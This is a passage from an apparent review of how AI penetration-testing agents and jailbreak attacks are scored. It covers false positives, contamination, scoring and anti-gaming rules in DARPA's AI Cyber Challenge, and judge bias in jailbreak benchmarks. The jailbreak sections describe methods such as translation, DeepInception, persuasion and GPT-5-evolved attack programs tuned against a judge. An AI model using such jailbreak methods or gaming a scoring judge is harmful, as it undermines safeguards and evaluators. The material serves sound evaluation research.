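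The scoring may exaggerate PentAGI's decline. Ethiack's software merges the runs without removing repeated findings. A known flaw reported in three runs counts once, because the extra copies are treated as duplicates, but an agent that made the same false claim in three runs would be penalised for three false positives. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools*, which describes another security company's benchmark, counts each distinct false positive once when it combines runs.

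An agent can have both high precision and high recall. In Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, Hackian had its highest recall with Claude Opus 5, at a precision of about 95%. Combining three runs with that model raised F1 from about 80% to 90%, but combining runs lowered F1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which produced many false positives. These results use a revised answer key, so they are not directly comparable with the May figures.

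A track record should state how many runs it combines and who chose among them. *ABSENTIA* gives recall for one run, for flaws found in at least one of five runs, and for flaws found in all five. NetSPI distinguishes a test that uses the answer key to pick the best of several reports from one in which the agent must submit a single report without seeing the key. Only the second kind of test is possible for a real customer.

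### Why rankings change from target to target

Even with constant skill, agents can swap places when the base rate changes. Compare a thorough agent, with 80% detection and 4% false alarms, and a cautious one, with 50% detection and 1% false alarms:

| Base rate | Thorough agent: precision | Cautious agent: precision | Thorough agent: F1 | Cautious agent: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 51% | 43% | 50% |
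| 50% | 95% | 98% | 87% | 66% |

The cautious agent has a higher F1 than the thorough one when flaws are rare, but a lower F1 when they are common. Its precision is higher in both rows, because its likelihood ratio is 50, compared with 20 for the thorough agent, and the base rate affects both agents equally. But if each agent chooses its own targets, the thorough one can report 95% precision on badly flawed systems while the cautious one gets 51% on sound ones.

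Agents also differ in which kinds of target they handle well. Conde and colleagues found that the ranking of systems could shift substantially from one application to another, so they recommend publishing results for each target as well as averages. The gap between agents on one kind of target can be very large. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Incalmo*, that succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, while the best earlier system succeeded on 3.

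Human testers' scores also vary with the target. NetSPI had trainee consultants test five applications after six months of preparation. Their average F1 ranged from 71.2% on one application to 38.9% on another, so an agent with an F1 of 50% would be well behind the trainees on the first and ahead of them on the second. NetSPI therefore divides an agent's F1 by the trainees' F1 on the same application before combining results.

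### Attempts without a verdict

Verifiers also raise false alarms, and the base rate affects them in the same way. Noumi and colleagues describe a chatbot test in which the software reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request.

They illustrate the problem with assumed figures. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 really succeed. A crude verifier accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so it accepts 45 real successes and 285 failures, a precision of 14%. A second verifier then checks the accepted attempts, keeping 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false ones. This raises precision to 57% but loses about 7 more real successes. It works only if the verifiers make independent mistakes, so asking the same model twice in different words may achieve little. If half the attempts had succeeded, the crude verifier alone would have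 reached 75% precision. The same verifier is therefore more precise when an agent attacks weak chatbots.

Sometimes a verifier cannot reach a verdict because the call fails, the model's provider blocks the response, or the response is in a format the verifier cannot read. Noumi and colleagues say that red-teaming software routinely records such attempts as failed attacks, and that they confirmed this in Microsoft's tool PyRIT. They argue that this hides real successes in particular, because a provider is more likely to block or cut off a response when the attack is working.

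Let u₁ be the share of successful attacks that get no verdict, and u₀ the same share for unsuccessful attacks. Recording attacks without a verdict as failures multiplies the verifier's likelihood ratio by (1 − u₁) / (1 − u₀), which is below 1 when u₁ exceeds u₀. If u₁ is 40% and u₀ is 10%, the crude verifier recognises 27 of the 50 successes instead of 45, and the chatbot looks safer than it is. Noumi and colleagues did not measure these shares, so the size of the bias in practice is unknown. They recommend a separate "unscoreable" category.

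Leaving out unfinished runs can distort a record in the agent's favour. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) excludes runs that ended because of a crash, a provider's refusal or a budget that ran out while the agent was still making progress. That is reasonable in a study of how well agents reason, but a customer pays for crashed runs too. NetSPI scores failed, timed-out and unusable runs as zero.

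Suppose an agent succeeds in six runs, fails in two and crashes in two. Its success rate is 75% if the crashes are left out and 60% if they count as failures. Publishing all three counts would let readers calculate either figure. Before seeing the results, evaluators also need to decide which crashes to exclude, or they can remove the runs that were going badly.

### Practice machines with published solutions

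A language model's training data may include the solution to a public practice machine. That makes the machine an easy target for the model, even if a newcomer would find it difficult. A high score on it may be weak evidence of how the agent would perform on an unfamiliar system.

Lovelace and colleagues tested two versions of PentestGPT, a system that uses language models to plan attacks, on three public machines with published walkthroughs. The older version ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and needed a person to enter its commands. It solved Metasploitable 2 in all five runs but got stuck on the other two, Bob and Tr0ll, after 7 to 9 of 14 steps. The newer, autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 solved each machine in all three runs that counted.

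The researchers credited a step on Bob or Tr0ll only if the transcript contained direct evidence, such as a command's output. This rules out unsupported claims of success, but it doesn't show whether the agent worked out a step or remembered it. The autonomous version later made three attempts on Enigma, a machine with a much longer chain of steps, this time with Claude Opus 5. None gained a foothold within the limit of 60 decisions. Either memorised solutions to the shorter machines or Enigma's length could explain the contrast.

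Contamination could have affected Ethiack's results as well, because all three of its targets are public. The researchers removed hints from vuln-bank, which originally displayed the name "Vulnerable Bank", but a model could still recognise the application from its other features. Now that the answer key is public too, future models may train on it.

Two of NetSPI's five applications are private, and the company scores them separately. The overall score is the geometric mean of the public and private results, so an agent that matches the trainees on the public applications but reaches only a quarter of their level on the private ones scores 50 out of 100. NetSPI also keeps transcripts, so reviewers can check whether a page title or logo revealed the target's identity. It warns that private applications may still share code with software that a model saw in training. Lovelace and colleagues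 think the most pressing need for future tests is a custom-built machine with no public walkthrough.

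## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: assigned code and a penalty for wrong submissions

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built autonomous systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, every system received the same code, so no team could improve its record by picking easy projects. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that language models could not have seen them in training.

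Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse the final using the organisers' database, the finalists' source code and discussions with both. The researchers include members of Team Atlanta, which won, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers.

Seven of the 42 teams in the semifinal reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers sent out 53 projects and scored 48, which came from 24 open-source repositories such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The 48 contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. In 16 projects, a system had 12 hours to search all the code. In the other 32, it had 6 hours to find flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed. At least eight projects had no planted flaw, but a system could still score there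 by finding a real, previously unknown flaw.

Because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted, they could calculate recall, which was impossible for XBOW's record on HackerOne. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that it had not planted, while a later analysis by Zhang and colleagues lists 25.

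### Four kinds of submission

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Crash input | Data that makes the program crash, which proves the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Alert judgement | A verdict on whether an alert from the organisers describes a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A claim that a crash input, a patch or an alert concern the same flaw | Up to 7, or down to −7 |

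The alerts imitated the output of static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it. The first three kinds of submission fell steadily in value, from full points at the start to half at the deadline.

A crash input is the closest equivalent to a red-teaming agent's finding. The organisers' software verified each input by running it, 100 times by default. Some systems tried each input only once, so they discarded valid findings for a planted flaw in systemd, a component of Linux, that caused a crash only on the second run. Counting only crashes makes verification dependable, but it excludes flaws in business logic, which are also a weak spot for XBOW's validators.

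A patch counted only if it stopped every crash input that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that one team's crash inputs could defeat another team's patch and lower that team's accuracy. Pooling the inputs tested each patch more thoroughly, but it also made a system's accuracy depend partly on which rivals took part.

### What a wrong submission costs

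DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives this formula for each project:

project score = (1 − (1 − r)^4) × points earned on the project

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones, counted within that project only. The part before the multiplication sign is the accuracy multiplier. DARPA intended it to cancel any points a system might gain from inaccurate submissions, and so discourage brute-force guessing.

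Suppose a system has submitted ten accurate crash inputs on one project, each worth the full 2 points. The table shows what happens as it adds inaccurate ones.

| Inaccurate submissions | r | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.9999 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.988 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.938 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 40% | 0.870 | 17.4 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.684 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.344 | 6.9 |

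At 90% accuracy, a system loses 0.01% of its points. At 50% it loses 6%, and at 40% it loses 13%.

Suppose this system has one more crash input that may be wrong. Submitting it would lower the score by 0.0014 points if it is wrong and raise the score by 2 points if it is right, so it is worth submitting if the chance that it is right is better than about 1 in 1,500.

A system with no accurate submissions on the project risks even less by guessing, because it has no points for the multiplier to reduce. A wrong guess only lowers the value of later successes. The first accurate crash input would earn 1.88 points after one wrong guess and 0.69 after nine.

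Sending a flood of guesses, however, is a poor strategy under this rule. If the first system sends 100 guesses and one is right, its accuracy drops to 10% and its score falls from 20 to 7.6. The same flood would earn the second system, which has no points to lose, only 0.08 points.

Between these extremes, the rule remains lenient. When submissions are numerous and all worth the same, one more wrong submission at accuracy r lowers the score by about 4r²(1 − r)³ times the value of a single submission. This loss is largest at an accuracy of 40%, where it is about 0.14, while one more right submission adds about 1.08. A submission then breaks even if its chance of being right is 0.14 / (0.14 + 1.08), or about 11%, and the break-even chance is lower at other accuracies. On HackerOne, by comparison, a report to an unpaid programme needed a 42% chance of acceptance to be worth the risk. The threshold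 in the final could be higher for a low-value submission on a project where the system had already earned many points, such as an alert judgement worth 1 point alongside several patches worth 6.

The rule for bundles was much harsher. A wrong bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have earned, so a system needed roughly a 50% chance of being right to break even. The teams were careful, mostly pairing a patch with the crash input they had used to write it, and 91 of the 99 bundles were correct. Only about half of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy were accurate. The harsher rule probably explains part of this difference, but pairing a patch with its own crash input is also easier than writing a good patch.

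The milder penalty did influence some decisions. Three teams had systems that could write patches without first finding an input that crashes the program, which is riskier. All three limited how many of these patches they sent and delayed sending them. Theori's system, for example, waited at least 45 minutes and also checked how well its earlier patches had done.

### Why silence earned nothing

A team's final score was the sum of its project scores. A skipped project added zero, and because the multiplier cannot exceed 1, perfect accuracy elsewhere could not make up for it. All 11 of the patches that counted for Shellphish, a university team, were accurate and earned 54.3 points. Team Atlanta had 31 accurate patches out of 37, which earned 171.0 points. A ranking by precision would have put Shellphish ahead of Team Atlanta.

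The alert judgements show the difference between precision and a summed score most clearly. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, 8 valid and 5 invalid.

| Team | Alerts answered | Right answers | Accuracy on answered alerts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Team Atlanta | 8 | 6 | 75% | 6.0 |
| Shellphish | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 13 | 10 | 77% | 9.7 |

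The system built by Trail of Bits, a New York security company, marked an alert valid only if it had already found a matching crash input. Otherwise it submitted no verdict, so it could never identify an invalid alert. 42-b3yond-6ug, a team from five universities, used a language model to judge every alert and earned almost ten times as many points with lower accuracy.

Teams can still advertise the more flattering number. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists an accuracy of over 80% on the alerts as evidence of superior validation. Zhang and colleagues give an even higher figure, but they also show that the team answered only 7 of the 13 alerts. Readers need this coverage figure, 54%, to interpret the accuracy.

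Summing points rewards guessing. A program that immediately called every alert valid would have been right on 8 of the 13 alerts and earned 8 points before any accuracy penalty, more than five of the seven finalists earned. A later section on the theory of forecasting tournaments covers penalties that remove this reward. Thirteen alerts are also too few to show that a system with 10 right answers judges alerts better than one with 8.

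### Counting the same flaw once

A system that reports two inputs that trigger the same flaw has found only one flaw. The organisers grouped crash inputs by comparing the crashes and by checking whether a patch they had prepared stopped both. Each team could score only once per flaw. Extra crash inputs did not affect accuracy, because varied inputs help to test patches. However, only the last input counted, so sending another one late reduced the points for speed.

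Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 crash inputs for a single planted flaw before it ran out of computing resources and broke down. A track record that counted raw findings would have made it look like the most productive system in the final, but removing duplicates left it with one finding.

The organisers treated redundant patches more strictly, because a maintainer has to read each one. After the deadline, they selected the smallest set of a team's patches that fixed every flaw the team had fixed, preferring specific patches to broad ones. Patches outside this set counted as inaccurate, even if they worked. Patches that failed only the tests of the program's normal functions were neutral, because developers often revise a patch after such a failure.

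DARPA settled these details in June 2025, less than three weeks before the scored round. lkmidas, a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes in *Two-year Recap* that treating crash inputs and patches differently created a "gamesmanship element". The team added two components to deal with it. One tested each patch against the crash inputs for other suspected flaws. If two patches each stopped the other's crashes, the system treated them as duplicates and sent only one. The team did this to protect its score, but a maintainer would also have wanted duplicates removed, so in this case the rule encouraged useful work.

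What counts as one flaw is still partly a matter of judgement. The organisers planted five flaws in the program shadowsocks, each the same mistake on a different line of one large function. They counted five, but some systems grouped the crashes by function and treated them as one. Three teams patched flaws there without having crash inputs for them, because a patch for one instance of the mistake also fixed the others. An evaluator counting by pattern would have recorded one finding, and neither count is obviously wrong.

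### How the penalty decided second place

The next table combines the scores and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. The counts of accurate submissions are calculated from their percentages, and some of the crash inputs are for real flaws.

| Team | Accurate crash inputs | Accurate patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
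| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Without the penalty, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. The multiplier put Trail of Bits ahead by 8.7 points, and second place paid $3 million, twice as much as third. Before the detailed results came out, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that it believed accuracy had been a determining factor.

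The two teams produced almost the same number of accurate patches, but Theori's system also submitted 43 inaccurate ones and Trail of Bits' submitted 5. Most maintainers would prefer Trail of Bits' system, so the penalty moved the ranking in a sensible direction. The penalty was still small, since Theori lost only 7% of its points even though about two-thirds of its patches were inaccurate. Fuzzing Brain lost 8% and still finished ahead of Shellphish, which submitted fewer patches, all of them accurate.

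Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's inaccurate patches came mostly in bursts on one or two projects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems wrote patches in parallel without checking for duplicates, so some may have been redundant rather than wrong. Calculating accuracy separately for each project limits the penalty for a burst to the project where it happens, but makes the penalty there larger. Theori's accuracy over all its submissions was about 52%, and a single multiplier based on that figure would have reduced the team's score by about 5% instead of 7%. A customer might care more about the burst than the average, because a maintainer who receives dozens of bad patches in one afternoon may stop reading them.

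### Easy flaws earned as much as hard ones

In the final, an accurate crash input was worth up to 2 points whether the flaw was obvious or obscure. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) had already made every flaw worth equal points for the sake of neutrality.

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues searched for them with parallel fuzzing, a standard technique in which several programs feed the software automatically varied inputs and record which ones make it crash. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws in at least one of three runs of up to six hours each. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

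This task was easier than the final, because the researchers ran the fuzzers only on the parts of each project they knew to be vulnerable. Still, 34 crash inputs would have equalled Theori's total and beaten four of the seven finalists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have ranked among the top three. Together, the finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers attribute these finds mainly to language models. Finding some of these flaws required building a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, or working out the effect of compressed or encoded text.

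Assigning the projects therefore didn't remove target selection completely, but it limited the benefit of choosing easy targets. Each system still decided where to look and which kinds of flaw to pursue, and it earned the same for each success. A system that pursued only the 34 easy flaws could have had perfect precision, but its recall would have been 54%.

The summed score also hides different strengths. 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used language models only in supporting roles. It earned 49.1 points for crash inputs in C and 21.1 in Java. Theori's system, which had language models search for suspicious code and then try to exploit it, earned 22.7 in C and 31.6 in Java. 42-b3yond-6ug had more points across the two languages, but Theori had the highest Java score of any team, and fuzzing found little in Java. The Java score matters more to a buyer with a large Java application.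 Giving more points for flaws that few systems find would make this difference visible, as described in the section on exams and surgery.

### Systems that stopped working

Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of the final's seven phases and Theori's stopped after the fourth, so neither earned anything on later projects. Other teams had smaller failures. Team Atlanta's system did not work on the Java projects based on the document library POI. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's software for submitting patches helps explain why the team had 41 accurate crash inputs but only 3 accurate patches.

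Team Atlanta won by almost 80%, and it gained most of its lead after its closest competitors had stopped running. Its system was certainly the most dependable. It is harder to say how much better it was at finding flaws, because the records are too incomplete to show reliably whether a system that missed a flaw had searched and failed or was no longer running. The Java results allow a better comparison, since the organisers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still working.

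A small fault can have a large effect on the score. In a practice round, Trail of Bits' system failed after 3 of 18 projects because of a problem with the length of a filename. When Trail of Bits later repeated the round, the system succeeded on all 18, according to the company's *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. Only one round was scored, so nobody knows how much a second would have changed the final ranking.

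Team Atlanta says the competition's format demanded extreme reliability. A track record should still list breakdowns separately from failed searches, as with crashed penetration tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers collect records that show why a system failed, and enter their own simple systems as a baseline.

### The semifinal's reward for variety

The semifinal in August 2024 used a different method to discourage systems from concentrating on one easy kind of flaw. It multiplied each team's score by a diversity multiplier:

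diversity multiplier = 1 + log(1 + F) / (2 × log(1 + T)) + log(1 + P) / (2 × log(1 + T))

F is the number of flaw types the system found, P is the number it patched, and T is the number in the competition. The types came from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The multiplier runs from 1 to 2, and the logarithm makes the first few types count most. In a competition with seven types, a system that finds and patches one type gets a multiplier of 1.33, three types get 1.67, and all seven get 2. If two systems have otherwise equal scores, the one that covers all seven types gets 50% more points than the one that covers a single type.

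This would work against the narrowing that Tava reported when training an attacker on success alone. But one example of each type earns full credit, so a system could find only the easiest flaw of each type. The multiplier therefore measures the variety of flaws but is a poor measure of their difficulty.

The final had no diversity multiplier. A multiplier was less necessary because the organisers had spread the planted flaws over 34 types and each flaw could score only once. When an agent chooses its own targets, nobody has spread the flaws across types in advance, so a reward for variety would be more useful, provided that the evaluator, not the agent's developer, assigns each flaw its type.

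The semifinal also had a different accuracy multiplier, which fell as the number of a team's inaccurate submissions across the whole competition rose, regardless of how many accurate ones it had sent. Duplicate findings counted as inaccurate. A team with 50 accurate submissions and 5 inaccurate ones would have had the same multiplier as a team with 5 of each. That rule discourages teams from submitting many findings, even when most are accurate. The final allowed productive systems more mistakes because it used the share of submissions that were inaccurate instead of the count.

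### An explicit rule against gaming

In DARPA's guides to both rounds, the organisers admit that they "cannot rule out loopholes" in the scoring formulas. Both guides list exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities as one of the grounds for disqualification. The semifinal guide also says that teams should work on finding and repairing flaws, not on analysing or defeating the scoring.

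More specific rules banned tricks that a formula would miss. A team could not "repair" a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory, or write a patch that hid the crash from the organisers' detection tools. In the final, DARPA also banned systems from comparing the assigned code with their own copies of the original project, or from looking for signs of the organisers' writing style. Either method could reveal a planted flaw without the system understanding why the code was unsafe, so success would not be evidence that it could find real flaws.

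These rules work only if someone can check that they were followed. The finalists had to give the organisers their source code, publish it under an open licence and send records of how their systems used language models. The organisers reserved the right to audit all of it. Readers of a vendor's published precision figure usually have none of this material.

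## Jailbreak benchmarks: fixed lists of requests and the attack success rate

Researchers who test attacks on language models often give every attacker the same list of requests that a well-behaved model should refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing website. The attacker tries to make the model comply and cannot drop the hard requests. Even so, the measured success rate of a single attack can differ by more than 90 percentage points depending on who judges the answers.

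### HarmBench and the fixed list

A jailbreak benchmark combines a list of requests, a target model, a budget of tries and a judge. The target model runs under particular settings, such as how much randomness goes into its answers. The budget limits how many answers the attacker may draw for each request. The judge, usually another language model, is the verifier. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get at least one successful answer.

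A request counts as a failure if the attacker gives up on it, so giving up lowers the attack success rate, whereas it can raise precision. But the attack success rate depends on all four components, so researchers can raise it without improving the attack.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. Those papers had not standardised the maximum length of the model's answer, and changing it could shift the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed this length, supplied a list of 510 harmful behaviours, and used the list to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack failed badly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

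The list has 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing. Developers are not allowed to tune an attack or a defence on the test behaviours, or on others with the same meaning. This is weaker protection than NetSPI's private applications, because the test behaviours are public and the rule relies on developers' honesty.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a judge and tested it on awkward cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Many earlier judges handled these cases poorly. Some earlier papers had measured an attack's success with the same metric the attack was built to maximise, which Mazeika and colleagues called "a practice that can lead to substantial gaming".

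HarmBench's judge counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. This separates a model's willingness to help from its ability, which makes sense when testing safety training. It also means that a success doesn't prove anyone could have done harm with the answer.

HarmBench is still in use, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standardised framework. Some researchers also still use AdvBench, an older list. Tests of agents that can operate software have moved to newer benchmarks, including DTap, which simulates business applications such as customer databases. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) explains that DTap's judge inspects the state of the simulated system after the attack, so an answer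 that merely sounds unsafe does not count as a successful attack. But an agent that is not capable enough to complete the harmful task also looks safe under this method.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers often draw conclusions by comparing results that were not measured in the same way. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the old one, but the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Those figures would give no basis for claiming that future patients will do better on the new drug.

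They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they care about, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources. Two success rates can then be compared meaningfully if they meet two conditions:

- The underlying probabilities are themselves worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence. Two-year and three-year survival fail this test.
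- Each rate accurately measures its own probability, which they call measurement validity. A biased judge or a badly chosen list violates this condition.

A confidence interval cannot repair either problem, because it covers only the random variation in a sample.

### How 1% per try becomes 98%

The clearest example in the paper is a method called Generation Exploitation. Its developers reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. They optimised the GCG attack on each request and then sampled one answer. For their own method, they sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated that one.

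For independent tries with a 1% chance of success each, the earlier formula for retries gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

An attack that almost always fails could therefore easily beat GCG's 31% if its developers allow it 392 tries, count any success among them, and give GCG only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the two figures measure different things, and that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the many candidate attacks it produces while optimising. They do not claim that GCG is the better attack.

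Readers cannot correct for a difference in the number of tries if they know only the average success rate. Suppose two attackers both average 20% on 100 requests with one try per request. The first always succeeds on the same 20 requests and never on the other 80. The second has a 20% chance on every request. With 49 tries per request, the first attacker still scores 20%, while the second scores almost 100%.

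Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the answers became more random, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none. Most of the gain came from combining random answers with many tries, rather than from the settings themselves.

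The same problem affects comparisons between jailbreaks and plain requests. In a large study by other researchers, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat with about 50 tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. Plain requests scored 31%, but they got only one try. Plain requests scored 83% when Chouldechova and colleagues gave them 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the small gap between 83% and 88% means little, but the result suggests that anyone who presents a new jailbreak should compare it with plain requests given the same number of tries.

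A follow-up study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), supports the argument by comparing two attacks on the model Vicuna 7B. An attack that rephrases requests scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and one called DeepInception scored 32% with a single answer. When both were allowed up to five answers, the rephrasing attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The smaller budget may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one. They did not repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary.

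A large budget can be reasonable, because a real attacker can ask a hundred times and a model that refuses once may still be unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each, and a Qwen3 judge counted at least one answer as a success for half of the requests. They recommend plotting success against the number of tries, which would show both how well an attack works on the first try and what a patient attacker could achieve.

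### Harmless requests on a harmful list

A fixed list moves the choice of requests from the attacker to whoever writes the list. The large study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests in 16 categories. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the model providers' rules forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that complying with two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of the borderline requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so.

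Harmless requests raise every attacker's score. Suppose 40 of the 160 requests are harmless and the model always answers them. An attacker that succeeds on 40% of the other 120 would score 55%, and one that succeeds on 20% would score 40%. The better attacker still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15, and the model looks less safe than it is.

Comparisons between categories are even less reliable, because nobody has checked that the requests in each are equally difficult. A model may appear more vulnerable to political misuse than to crime only because the political requests are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

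### When the judge changes the ranking

Let a be the true success rate, and let d and f be the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, as earlier for agents. Leaving aside answers the judge cannot score, the expected result is

observed rate = d × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that an attack actually breaks half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet on average it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge counts 76% of real successes (d) and 16% of failures (f) as successes for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second. Neither knowing the judge's overall accuracy nor using the same judge for both models would reveal the problem.

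Real rankings have reversed in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper in which the success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by ChatGPT. Haiku therefore seemed safer than Sonnet under the first judge but much less safe under the second.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching accepts any answer that contains no stock phrase of refusal. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a Qwen3 model that checks whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. These are their results for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models:

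| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers looked at the 50 answers from Vicuna that their scoring model had selected for this attack. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

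The Qwen3 judge accepted many DeepInception answers while the classifier accepted none, so Qwen3 is not consistently the strictest of the three. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people independently label the individual answers, so their study shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares judges with human labels and reports each judge's false-positive rate separately, because false positives directly inflate the success rate.

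Two laboratories can use identical requests, budgets and judges and still get a misleading ranking if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and each attack. They exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a flaw exists, because one valid example is enough.

### AgenticRed, evolved against the score

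A fixed list also gives developers something to optimise. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write programs that attack language models. In each generation, GPT-5 proposed several programs. The one with the highest success rate on a small set of HarmBench requests joined an archive that informed the next generation. HarmBench's own classifier judged whether the attacks succeeded.

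The resulting attackers reached success rates of 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B. The method that inspired part of their starting material had reached 60%, 88% and 80%. These scores are high, but the judge that produced them also guided the evolution. The programs could also consult a judge while running and stop once an attack succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues had warned about this kind of arrangement.

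Yuan and colleagues recognised the risk and ran several further tests. They evaluated the finished attackers on held-out requests with StrongREJECT, a judge that grades answers from 0 to 1. The attackers averaged 0.58 on Llama 2, 0.59 on Llama 3 and 0.85 on Qwen3. AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier method, averaged 0.12 on Llama 2 and 0.23 on Llama 3, so the new attackers kept a large lead under a judge that had not been used to develop them. The 0.58 is less flattering than 96%, though the two are on different scales, since an average of 0.58 could mean many half-useful answers or a mixture of excellent and useless ones.

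The researchers also asked five people to assess 200 answers. Measured against the majority verdict, HarmBench's judge had a precision of 91% and a recall of 93%. Its specificity, the share of failed attacks that it correctly rejected, was only 75%. These figures imply that people counted 148 answers as successes and that the judge wrongly accepted 13 of the other 52. The judge's errors nearly cancelled out in this sample, and it accepted 151 answers. But, as with the crude verifier in the earlier chatbot example, the errors matter more when successes are rare. At a true success rate of 10%, this judge would give a rate of about 32%.

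The attackers also scored 100% on two other lists, AdvBench and ClearHarm. The AdvBench result is only partly independent of the HarmBench result, because Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard behaviours partly on AdvBench.

### What the choice of model adds

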